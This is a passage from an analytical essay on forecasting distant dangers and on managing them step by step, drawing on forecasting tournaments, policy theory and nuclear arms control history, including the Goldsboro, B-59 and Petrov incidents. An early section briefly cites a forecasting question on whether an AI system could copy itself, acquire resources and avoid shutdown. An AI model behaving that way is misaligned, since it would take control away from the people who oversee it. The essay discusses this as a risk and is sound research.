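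The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. So the groups expected most of their disagreement to remain even if good evidence emerged over the next seven years.

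The two groups came much closer together when the researchers asked about a longer period. Their figures for 2100 had differed by a factor of more than 160. For the next thousand years, the worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. According to the 2025 version of the study, summarised in the Wharton School's profile *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock*, the difference shrank when the questions moved from 2100 to 2500 and beyond.

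Compounding small yearly risks can widen disagreement over a century and narrow it over much longer periods. If two people estimate the yearly risk at 0.1% and 1%, the gap between their total risks grows to about 70 percentage points after some 250 years. It then shrinks, because the higher total is already near 100% while the lower one keeps rising. People who disagree about how soon something will happen can therefore agree that it will probably happen eventually.

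However, the researchers also broadened the thousand-year question to include, besides extinction, the loss of half the population to AI and a fall in human well-being to a very low level. Some of the agreement must come from these additions, but the published medians do not show how much. Timing clearly matters too. Nearly everyone expected AI to outperform humans at most economically relevant thinking by 2100, but the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

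The two groups reached these dates from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Nothing likely to happen in the next few years could refute either starting point.

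Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found a similar pattern by a different method in *Why They Disagree*. They used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, many of them prominent in technology, and had human coders check a sample. Guests who disagreed about whether AI threatened human existence mostly differed in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and seldom disagreed about present facts. Values and definitions mattered more when guests discussed relationships between people and AI.

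People whose forecasts differ widely can still agree on policy. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die in the same way as to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Another called 1% a high risk. These participants might have supported drastic measures despite their moderate forecasts. Von Neumann, by contrast, recommended patience despite his alarming forecast.

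### Does distance itself make people extreme?

There is very little direct evidence on whether projecting a danger further ahead makes people's positions more extreme. To test this directly, researchers could show people with similar views projections of the same danger, set ten years ahead for a randomly chosen half and a hundred years ahead for the rest, and compare the policies each half supported. None of the forecasting studies did this, and neither did the psychological experiments that people most often use to explain why distance might lead to extremity.

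The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about distant things than about near ones. In one experiment, participants imagined an event, such as a camping trip, in either the near or the more distant future and sorted a list of related objects into groups. Those who imagined a distant event used fewer and broader groups. In other experiments, people gave more weight to an option's desirability and less to its practicality when the option was further in the future. Students choosing an assignment for later in the term, for example, cared more about whether it was interesting and less about whether it was hard.

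If people think about the next century abstractly, they may favour a world government or a total ban because the result is attractive, and overlook how hard it would be to achieve. Cynthia Soderberg and colleagues pooled 267 experiments in 2015 and found that distance had a medium-sized effect on how abstractly people think, though studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. These experiments mostly concern small matters, often only weeks or months away. Thinking abstractly might also make a danger feel less urgent, which would lead people to neglect it rather than support extreme measures.

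Group polarisation is the tendency of like-minded people to adopt more extreme views after they talk to one another. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested it in Colorado in 2005. They formed ten groups of about six people, each drawn entirely from either Boulder, a liberal city, or Colorado Springs, a conservative one. Participants gave their opinions on three issues privately, discussed the issues and tried to agree, and then gave their opinions privately again.

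One issue was whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming. The Boulder groups favoured it at first and more strongly afterwards. Many people in the Colorado Springs groups were neutral at first and opposed it afterwards. Opinions became more alike within each group and further apart between the two cities.

The same thing happened with affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, neither of which depends on a long-range forecast. Talking to like-minded people can therefore make opinions more extreme even without a long projection. This is another possible explanation for extreme positions among campaigners, who spend a lot of time with people who agree with them. A longer horizon might strengthen the effect, since events would take longer to correct a group's views, but the experiment did not test that.

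Philip Fernbach and colleagues proposed a different cause in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013). They asked Americans to rate how well they understood policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions and sanctions on Iran, and then to explain step by step how the policies would work. After explaining, people rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. Others who only listed reasons for their opinions did not become more moderate.

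Trying to explain how a policy would work leads people to admit that they understand it less well than they thought, but it does not appear to moderate their positions. Earlier experiments had found both effects, which suggested that asking supporters of grand schemes such as world government to explain how they would work might reduce their enthusiasm. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated two of those experiments in three preregistered studies, published in 2021, and found only the first effect. People may well overrate their understanding of distant dangers, but there is no good evidence that this makes their views extreme.

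### Expecting the end and looking after oneself

The evidence on despair comes mostly from surveys. In 2013 Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley surveyed about 2,000 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Just over half saw at least a 50% chance that "our way of life" would end within a century, and about a quarter said the same of human extinction. About half of the respondents agreed that the world's future looked grim, "so we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love".

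The psychologist Steven Pinker used this survey in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) to argue that constant warnings of doom can do harm. He pointed out that most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed with the statement about looking after oneself. If humanity is finished anyway, he asked, why would anyone give up fossil fuels or press governments to rethink their nuclear weapons?

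The worry is reasonable, but fear can also lead people to act, and some researchers began studying existential risk because they were alarmed. The survey gives this objection some support, since almost 80% of respondents agreed that people need to transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future. About half agreed with the grim statement, so at least a quarter or so must have agreed with both. People who focus on looking after their families can also vote for a carbon tax.

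The survey also did not vary the horizon or follow people over time, so it cannot show that a belief about the next century caused anyone to withdraw. People who had already lost faith in politics might be more inclined both to expect collapse and to concentrate on home and family.

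## How dealing with dangers step by step works, and what it requires

Forecasts of distant dangers are often wrong, and people who disagree about them rarely persuade one another. Dealing with dangers step by step might require less foresight, because it replaces one large decision with a series of limited measures that people can revise as they learn.

### Popper's argument for small changes

The philosopher Karl Popper called his version "piecemeal social engineering". It is best known from *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), but Popper had already explained it in a 1940 lecture, which the technology blogger leontrolski (2022) reprints in *Karl Popper on rewrites*. Popper opposed utopian planners, who design an ideal society and then rebuild the existing one to match. He wanted reformers to look for and fight "the greatest and most urgent evils", changing one institution at a time.

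He argues, in part, that nobody can calculate the effects of rebuilding a whole society, because nobody has enough experience of doing it. An engineer can design an entire factory on paper, but only because earlier engineers made many small mistakes with earlier machines. A government that changes one institution also has some chance of working out which effects came from the change.

A sweeping plan inconveniences many people for a long time, so the planners have to ignore complaints, including reasonable ones. As a result, even a well-meaning dictator cannot find out whether the plan is working. India's Emergency fits this description, since the government discovered how much people hated the sterilisations when it lost the next election.

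Popper did not object to large aims. In 1940 he thought, optimistically, that creating institutions to prevent armed aggression between states was "not even a very difficult problem".

His argument is harder to apply to predicted dangers. He thought people could agree about existing evils because those who suffer can judge for themselves, and others can hardly deny that they would not want to change places with them. Nobody is suffering yet from a danger forecast for 2080, so people disagree about it much as they disagree about ideal societies.

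### Muddling through

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom described a similar method for everyday administration in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959). He called it the branch method and compared it with the textbook approach, which he called the root method, in a table partly reproduced in the University of Utah's *Muddling Through*. In the root method, officials first decide on their values and then look for the policy that best serves those values. In the branch method, they compare a few policies that differ only slightly from the present one, and work out what they value as they choose. For example, officials who must choose between slightly more inflation and slightly more unemployment only need to decide which they prefer in that case, not how much each matters in general.

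Lindblom gave four reasons for taking small steps, quoted in *DoD should control R&D programs incrementally, not through lifecycle controls predicted up-front* (2020), a post on a military procurement blog. Officials know roughly what a small step will do, because they have taken similar ones before. They don't have to predict the effects of a big jump, because no step has to solve the problem for good. Each new step tests the predictions behind the last one. And officials can often correct a mistake fairly quickly.

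Lindblom also relied on competition between interest groups. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, a review of his theory fifty years on, he thought that every important interest had a watchdog, so a policy that neglected such an interest would soon meet resistance. This is a weak point for distant dangers, because people who will live in 2100 have no watchdog except those who choose to speak for them now.

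Jonathan Bendor concludes in *Incrementalism* (2015) that research since 1959 has strengthened Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning, but that the evidence for Lindblom's own method is more mixed. *Assessing incrementalism* gives one reason to doubt the method, which is that leaders who know little about a problem aren't automatically cautious, and those who want to look decisive may take a large gamble.

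### Preventing harm and recovering from it

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, applied this kind of thinking to technological risk. In his 1988 book on safety, quoted in *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007), he distinguished two strategies. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear, "learning to bounce back".

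Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience needs much less prediction, but it needs a large stock of resources with many uses, such as wealth, knowledge, energy and competent organisations.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Wildavsky (1979) argued in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, that the accident was no reason to demand proof of safety in advance. The steam engine would have failed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and people make them safer by using them and correcting the faults. He added that a society that uses its resources to guard against every harm it can imagine will have fewer left to deal with harms it did not foresee.

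But in the same letter he proposed guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms and relying on variety for the rest. He would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy industry, because a fault in a dominant technology affects everyone at once. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had gone further in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, writing that where the slightest error could cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover". So the best-known advocate of resilience made an exception for the kind of danger that most worries people who make long-range projections.

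Anticipation may also need less knowledge than Wildavsky thought. Seth Baum's *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (2015) points out that Venetians during the Black Death knew something was spreading the disease, though they knew nothing about bacteria. Venice later isolated ships and travellers on that basis.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why it is hard to know when to control a technology. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote in a summary quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), and by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. In the meantime, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people and institutions adjust their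 behaviour to the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it obstruct control.

Oil companies, for example, began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, and carmakers then built engines that needed leaded fuel. When governments acted on the evidence of harm in the 1970s, they had to wait for refineries and cars to change. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021.

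Collingridge wanted people to prefer technologies and policies they could easily correct, and to watch for signs of error, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. This advice is useful only when there is a choice, and the technology easiest to correct may be much less useful than its rival.

The contrast in the dilemma is also a little overstated. People often know something early on, and they can sometimes change an established technology quickly if a good substitute exists.

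### When waiting is cheaper than acting

A simple example shows when it is better to wait and learn. Suppose a danger has a 30% chance of being real. If it is real and nobody prevents it, it will cause a loss of 100. A measure costing 40 would prevent the loss.

Acting now costs 40. Never acting has an expected cost of 30% of 100, which is 30, so never acting looks better. But people could also wait until they learn whether the danger is real, and pay for the measure only if it is. The risk is that the danger strikes before they find out. If that happens in a tenth of the cases where the danger is real, the expected cost of waiting is

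0.3 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40) = 13.8

Waiting is easily the best of the three. But if the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the expected cost of waiting rises to

0.3 × (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 40) = 40.8

Acting now still costs 40, so it is slightly better. The break-even loss is about 973.

People usually have more than these three options, and the table adds two. One is to wait but take a small precaution that costs 5 and halves the chance that the danger strikes first. The other is to act now with a partly reversible measure, which recovers 30 of the 40 if the danger turns out not to be real.

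| Policy | Expected cost if the loss is 100 | Expected cost if the loss is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 30 | 300 |
| Act now | 40 | 40 |
| Wait and learn | 13.8 | 40.8 |
| Wait, with a small precaution | 17.9 | 31.4 |
| Act now, and partly undo it if there is no danger | 19 | 19 |

With the larger loss, both added options are better than either a permanent measure or simply waiting. Step-by-step handling therefore differs from delay because it may well involve acting early, as long as the early measures are cheap or easy to undo.

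Collingridge's dilemma makes waiting more expensive. When the loss is 100, waiting costs 24.6 instead of 13.8 if the measure costs twice as much later. If the measure costs three times as much, its cost of 120 exceeds the loss, so nobody would pay for it and waiting is the same as never acting.

The example also shows that handling dangers step by step requires projections. Somebody has to judge whether the loss would be closer to 100 or 1,000, and how likely it is to come without warning. A person who distrusts all long-range projections cannot tell whether waiting is safe.

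### The five conditions

Dealing with dangers step by step works well when errors are survivable, harm appears early, people learn faster than the danger grows, they can reverse their measures, and someone has the power and the motive to act.

An error is survivable if the society that made it can still apply the lesson. This is a low standard. India recovered from its sterilisation campaign and changed its policy, but that did nothing for the people who died from the operations. Some dangers may not meet even this standard, because the first error could leave a society unable to apply the lesson.

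Responding to a danger step by step can come too late when the harm takes decades to appear, as it did with asbestos. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. But mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually develops decades after exposure, so each year's use seemed safer than it was. Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999. More than two decades later, over 2,000 people a year there were still dying of mesothelioma, because the ban could not help those who had already breathed in the dust.

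Whether people learn fast enough depends on how fast the danger grows. Suppose people need five years to notice a problem, agree on a measure and carry it out. If the problem doubles every ten years, it will be about 41% larger by the time they act. If it doubles every year, it will be 32 times as large, and a measure designed for the original problem will probably fail.

Repealing a law may not undo its effects. China ended its one-child limit, but births kept falling. *Assessing incrementalism* describes this as a general weakness in Lindblom's theory, because early choices create habits and interests that make later choices harder to change. A series of small steps can therefore lead to a situation that is hard to leave, even if each step looked reversible at the time.

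People also have to act on what they learn. In the example with a loss of 100, if a government that discovers the danger is real takes the measure only half the time, the expected cost of waiting rises from 13.8 to 21.9. With a loss of 1,000, it rises from 40.8 to about 170. *Lindblom's lament* notes that Lindblom wrote very little about the possibility that governments would do nothing. When a danger crosses borders, a single government may not have enough power to deal with it, which is why states negotiated arms control treaties and the Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer.

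One remedy is to decide in advance what evidence will lead to action. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *AI Exposure Scores* for the effects of AI on jobs. They think policies with clear triggers will survive forecasting errors better than policies built on one forecast. A trigger helps only if the warning comes in time and the government then acts as it promised. But having one makes inaction harder to excuse, because officials can no longer argue about how much evidence is enough.

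### Jonas and the priority of bad forecasts

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued for nearly the opposite of trial and error in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He thought that when humanity's future is at stake, people should give a forecast of disaster more weight than a forecast of success, even if the disaster is less likely.

Jonas contrasted modern technology, which advances in huge steps over a short time, with evolution, which proceeds by small changes and leaves ages for mistakes to be corrected. He also thought technology gathers momentum. People are free to take the first step, but later ones become harder to refuse, so they should be most careful at the beginning. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but Jonas concluded that people should foresee as much as they can and hold back when the forecast is bad enough.

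His other main argument is that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, which includes people who never agreed to the bet. Someone may risk their own property, and because almost every action affects others, everyone has to risk other people's interests to some extent. Jonas allowed that a leader might risk a great deal to escape a terrible evil, but he denied that anyone could risk everything for an improvement, because humanity can live without it.

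Jonas and Popper both started from the observation that people recognise evil more easily than good. Popper concluded that reformers should deal with the suffering they can see. Jonas thought the worst evils of technology were still in the future and nobody could see them yet, so people had to imagine them deliberately and let fear guide their choices. He also considered it very unjust to mock those who raise the alarm when the disaster does not happen, since they forecast it in order to prevent it.

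Jonas's rule is persuasive when one option risks catastrophe and the alternative is merely disappointing, but it is much less helpful when every option comes with a terrible forecast. In the late 1940s Bertrand Russell argued that the Western powers should threaten the Soviet Union with war before it had nuclear weapons. There were bad forecasts both for making the threat and for not making it, so someone following Jonas would still have had to compare probabilities. Jonas also thought an autocratic government might be better at imposing the necessary sacrifices, a view open to Popper's objection that autocrats silence the people who could tell them they are wrong.

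### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, which governments have adopted, resembles Jonas's rule but is milder. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage. San Francisco's 2003 law, which Wildavsky and Wildavsky quote, has similar wording but leaves out "cost-effective".

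In this form, the principle rules out little more than the bad argument that action should wait until the danger is certain. In the example above, acting now is slightly better than waiting if the loss is 1,000, even though the danger is only 30% likely to be real.

Wildavsky and Wildavsky object that people who invoke the principle assume that regulation does no harm to health. This is a good objection to stronger versions of the principle, which forbid an activity until its promoters prove it safe. A ban on a new medicine can also kill people, so a regulator who applied such a rule consistently would have to forbid both the medicine and the ban. The objection is less fair to San Francisco's law, which also told officials to compare alternatives, including doing nothing, and to count the full costs.

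Critics also say that precaution leads to a lot of needless regulation. In a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms and found only four in which governments had clearly regulated something harmless. The number is low partly because they did not count cases where scientists still disagreed about the risk. The finding still suggests that lists of famous false alarms need checking.

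### Do small steps favour those already in power?

Within a few years, critics attacked Lindblom's method as conservative. The Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror argued in 1964 that small steps are enough only if present policies are mostly satisfactory, and if problems and the means of dealing with them change little. A new technology can easily change both the problems and the means, leaving officials with no record of similar steps to learn from. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni added in 1967 that bargaining between interest groups favours the strongest. He proposed "mixed scanning", in which governments occasionally review their whole direction and take small steps in between.

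Lindblom replied in "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" (1979) that change by small steps need not be slow. A rapid series of small steps can change a society more, and sooner, than a drastic reform once in a generation. Small steps also provoke less opposition, so governments can take more of them. He blamed the slowness of American politics on the many people who can veto a proposal, and pointed out that they block small changes as well as large ones.

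He conceded the point about power. By then he thought that business had far more influence than other groups, and that the largest questions about the economy hardly came up for debate. This undermines his earlier confidence in watchdogs. If the companies that profit from a dangerous technology also have the most influence in the bargaining, a long series of small steps may never lead to the measures that would cost them most.

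In *We can work it out*, the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024) compares reformers who accept only immediate improvements to hill climbers who only walk uphill. They will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if there is a much higher one across the valley. Lindblom's reply about speed does not answer this problem, because moving faster doesn't help them reach the higher hill. Alexander thinks governments should sometimes tackle several connected problems together and accept that things may get worse for a while. This is a third option besides Popper's single reforms and the complete rebuilding of society. Alexander's examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of the British Labour government after 1945.

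People who accept a period of worse conditions to reach a better outcome need some reason to believe in that outcome, and for a distant danger, that reason will usually be another long-range projection. The New Deal also involved much trial and error. In 1932 Roosevelt called for "bold, persistent experimentation", and said that if a method failed, the country should admit it and try another. When the Supreme Court struck down his system of industrial codes in 1935, his government kept some of its labour rules in new laws and dropped much of the rest.

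## Nuclear weapons: what was done, and how much was luck

Governments first tried to deal with nuclear weapons through a single comprehensive plan. When it failed, they turned to limited measures that each addressed one part of the danger. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but it is much less clear how much the measures contributed to this.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed putting nuclear energy under international control. The proposal's main author was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. A new Atomic Development Authority would control every uranium and thorium mine in the world, oversee nuclear research and production, and license peaceful uses (Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). Secrecy would then matter much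 less, since nobody can make a bomb without uranium, however much they know. The committee relied on openness and inspections more than on punishment.

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch made it much stricter, and in June he told the delegates, "We must elect World Peace or World Destruction." Under his version, countries that broke the rules would face automatic punishment, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. Automatic punishment went much further than the committee had recommended, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The United States would destroy its own bombs only once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build one.

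Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with disarmament first and controls afterwards. Either order required one side to trust the other during the transition. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs with no reliable way to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own, which it was secretly trying to do.

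The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals on 31 December 1946. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and the US Department of Energy's history *International Control* calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

Gentler terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses cables from Stalin's papers to show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely. They added a call for permanent international inspection to the Soviet position after Americans criticised its absence. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Oppenheimer also put much of the blame on the Soviet government.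 But he thought the United States should have talked to Soviet leaders directly, and he called Baruch's plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

Even if both sides had signed, the plan would have run into trouble within a few years. It depended on uranium being rare, and by the 1950s prospectors had found far too much of it for one authority to control every mine.

### The limited measures

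Apart from a 1959 treaty that banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica, the superpowers first agreed to restrict their own nuclear activities in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. During the crisis, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had waited hours for each other's messages. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled giving his coded telegrams for Moscow to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. They used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, when Washington explained why American planes had suddenly taken off from a carrier in the Mediterranean.

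The test ban that the superpowers and Britain signed that August mainly reduced fallout, by moving their tests underground. Radioactive strontium from atmospheric tests had been turning up in children's teeth. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, and both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before.

Other measures were meant to stop anyone from using a weapon without permission. In 1960 a group of American congressmen and scientists visited an air base in Germany where, one of them recalled, a single young American with a rifle was guarding American bombs already loaded on German planes. Two years later Kennedy ordered locks for the American warheads in Europe, so that nobody could arm them without a code. But Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force defeated the purpose of the codes for its Minuteman missiles by setting them to eight zeros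 until 1977. The Air Force denies this.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 addressed the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them promised not to acquire them, and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology, and a promise from the countries with nuclear weapons to negotiate disarmament. The IAEA, founded in 1957, is a weaker version of the authority Oppenheimer wanted, since it checks nuclear material instead of owning it. At first its inspectors mostly looked at sites governments declared, and Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s. After inspectors discovered this in 1991, the agency's members gave them wider powers. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left in 2003, but South Africa dismantled six finished bombs and joined.

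In 1972 the superpowers limited both their missiles and their defences against missiles. They limited defences because each side expected to answer the other's by building more missiles. Defences could also tempt a country to strike first in a crisis, because even a poor defence might stop the few missiles that the victim had left. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country only two defended sites, later reduced to one. A separate agreement froze the number of missile launchers, but not the number of warheads, so both sides fitted several warheads to each missile and the arsenals kept growing.

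Soviet leaders had refused to let foreign inspectors in since the Baruch Plan of 1946, but by 1972 this mattered less. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. One of the main obstacles to agreement had been removed by a technology that did not exist in 1946 and that no one planning then could have relied on.

By 1987 the Soviet Union was willing to accept inspectors too. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Some of these could reach their targets within about ten minutes, which left almost no time to check whether a warning was real. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The START treaty of 1991 then limited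 each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules, and New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads.

The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986 and 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, a fall of 83%. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated), which gives both figures, points out that most of the fall happened in the 1990s, although officials often credit recent arms control agreements. Some of the fall did not come from treaties. In autumn 1991, President George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, with no inspections.

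### Three other explanations

The newspaper column *AI race needs human judgment and restraint* (Dobie, 2026) gives what is probably the usual view, that arms control and the fear of mutual destruction have together managed the threat "so far." The timing casts doubt on the role of arms control. The superpowers had no hotline or test ban for seventeen years after the Baruch Plan, a period that included the Korean War and the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Those limited measures therefore cannot explain how they survived what many historians consider the most dangerous period. The largest cuts came when the Cold War was already ending, so better relations probably caused much of the disarmament, rather than the reverse.

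Deterrence, the fear of retaliation, explains the early period better. In 1962 Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy secretly promised to remove American ones from Turkey, because both feared where the crisis was heading. But nuclear weapons did not always make enemies cautious. Both sides had them when China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969, and when India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 even though Israel probably had them too.

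The effects of deterrence are also hard to separate from those of the limited measures, because several of the measures were meant to make deterrence safer. The 1972 treaty on missile defences, for example, deliberately left both populations open to retaliation. Anyone who credits deterrence alone still has to explain why it remained stable while the weapons and the plans for using them changed so much.

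Mueller has argued since the 1980s that nuclear weapons were mostly irrelevant to the absence of a third world war. The great powers had just been through two ruinous wars, the winners were broadly content with what they had, and none of them wanted another. He compared nuclear war to a jump from a fiftieth-floor window and conventional war to a jump from the fifth floor. He said the higher jump is more horrifying, but hardly anyone who is reasonably content with life will try either.

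The comparison is good, but leaders have sometimes believed they could win a conventional war quickly, while nobody expects to gain anything by jumping from the fifth floor. As von Neumann pointed out, the revulsion against war after 1918 also did not last. Mueller replies that almost nobody except Hitler wanted the Second World War in Europe. That may be right, but then peace depends on there not being another Hitler. The war in Ukraine doesn't settle the matter. Russia has tried to conquer its neighbour, but Russia and the NATO countries have avoided fighting each other directly, as both Mueller and believers in deterrence would expect.

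Neither explanation accounts well for accidents. A false alarm can start a war that nobody wants, and keeping weapons ready to fire at short notice makes deterrence credible but also makes accidents more likely. Near misses are therefore the best evidence about the remaining explanation, luck. For each one, it helps to ask what prevented disaster and whether it was there by design.

### Goldsboro, 1961

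On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of several megatons. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarises the investigation by Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' electrical systems. As the plane came apart, it pulled out the first bomb's safety pins, as a crew would have done in a deliberate attack. The bomb's parachute opened and it began the steps that lead to an explosion. It did not explode because a switch the crew controlled from the plane was still set to "safe".

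The second bomb's parachute did not open, so a timer never started the high-voltage battery. When the bomb hit the ground, the shock turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside the switch that the bomb needed to explode.

People have drawn different conclusions from the same switch. Parker Jones, a safety expert at Sandia, later wrote a memo headed "How I learned to mistrust the H-Bomb". According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), Jones counted four safety mechanisms on the first bomb. One did not work in the air and the plane's break-up had defeated two more, leaving only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch". The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *Final Switch Goldsboro 1961* (2013) that Jones was correcting a popular account that had exaggerated the size of the bombs, among other things,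 so he was not trying to make the accident sound worse than it was.

On the first bomb, the switch that served as the last safeguard worked as its designers intended. But the same type of switch had failed in other incidents, and the second bomb showed that a crash could turn it to "armed". The second bomb's protection came partly from unplanned damage.

One explosion in North Carolina might not have led to a war, but Sandia experts had warned in 1959 that "an accident might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war".

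### The submarine B-59, 1962

In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four submarines toward Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. American commanders did not know about these torpedoes. On 27 October, American ships hunting one of the submarines, B-59, dropped small practice charges to signal it to surface.

According to documents and recollections collected by the National Security Archive (2022), the submarine B-59 had come up at night to recharge its batteries. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, climbed the conning tower and met searchlights, cannon fire and planes passing 20 or 30 metres overhead. Savitsky thought that war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. He could not get down quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and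 not attacking, and called him back. Nobody passed the order on to the officer in charge of the torpedo. In the popular version, which a magazine piece in Nautilus roughly follows, the submarine is instead trapped under water, Savitsky and a third officer want to fire the torpedo, and Arkhipov refuses to agree.

The evidence for this version is fairly weak. The four men who said that Savitsky called for the torpedo did not witness the exchange on the tower, and one of them, Ryurik Ketov, commanded a different submarine. Arkhipov witnessed it, but in his only public account, given in 1997, he avoided mentioning the nuclear torpedo or his own part. He said only that a captain in that position might have dived and concluded that he was at war. He also resented the journalist who had made the story public, so he had a motive to play it down. The National Interest's *Exposed* adds that the warhead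 needed some preparation, and that people disagree about how close Savitsky came to launching the torpedo.

Even on the most cautious reading, an exhausted captain with a nuclear weapon briefly believed that the enemy was attacking him. The torpedo had no lock to stop him from firing it, and he had no line to Moscow. Arkhipov was the brigade's chief of staff and had to sail on one of its submarines, but he could as easily have been on one of the other three.

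### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre south of Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the system was new and unreliable, and ground radar had detected nothing. He later said he had been only about half sure. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

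The timing made the error dangerous, since Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier and US-Soviet relations were terrible. But Petrov could not launch anything himself. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that a different report from him would have led to an attack, because Soviet commanders would have looked for radar confirmation and did not plan to launch on a satellite warning alone.

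If Podvig is right, the incident was at least partly a success for safeguards. But the other checks never had to work that night, so nobody knows how the elderly, suspicious Soviet leaders would have acted with a few minutes to decide.

### Did the safeguards work?

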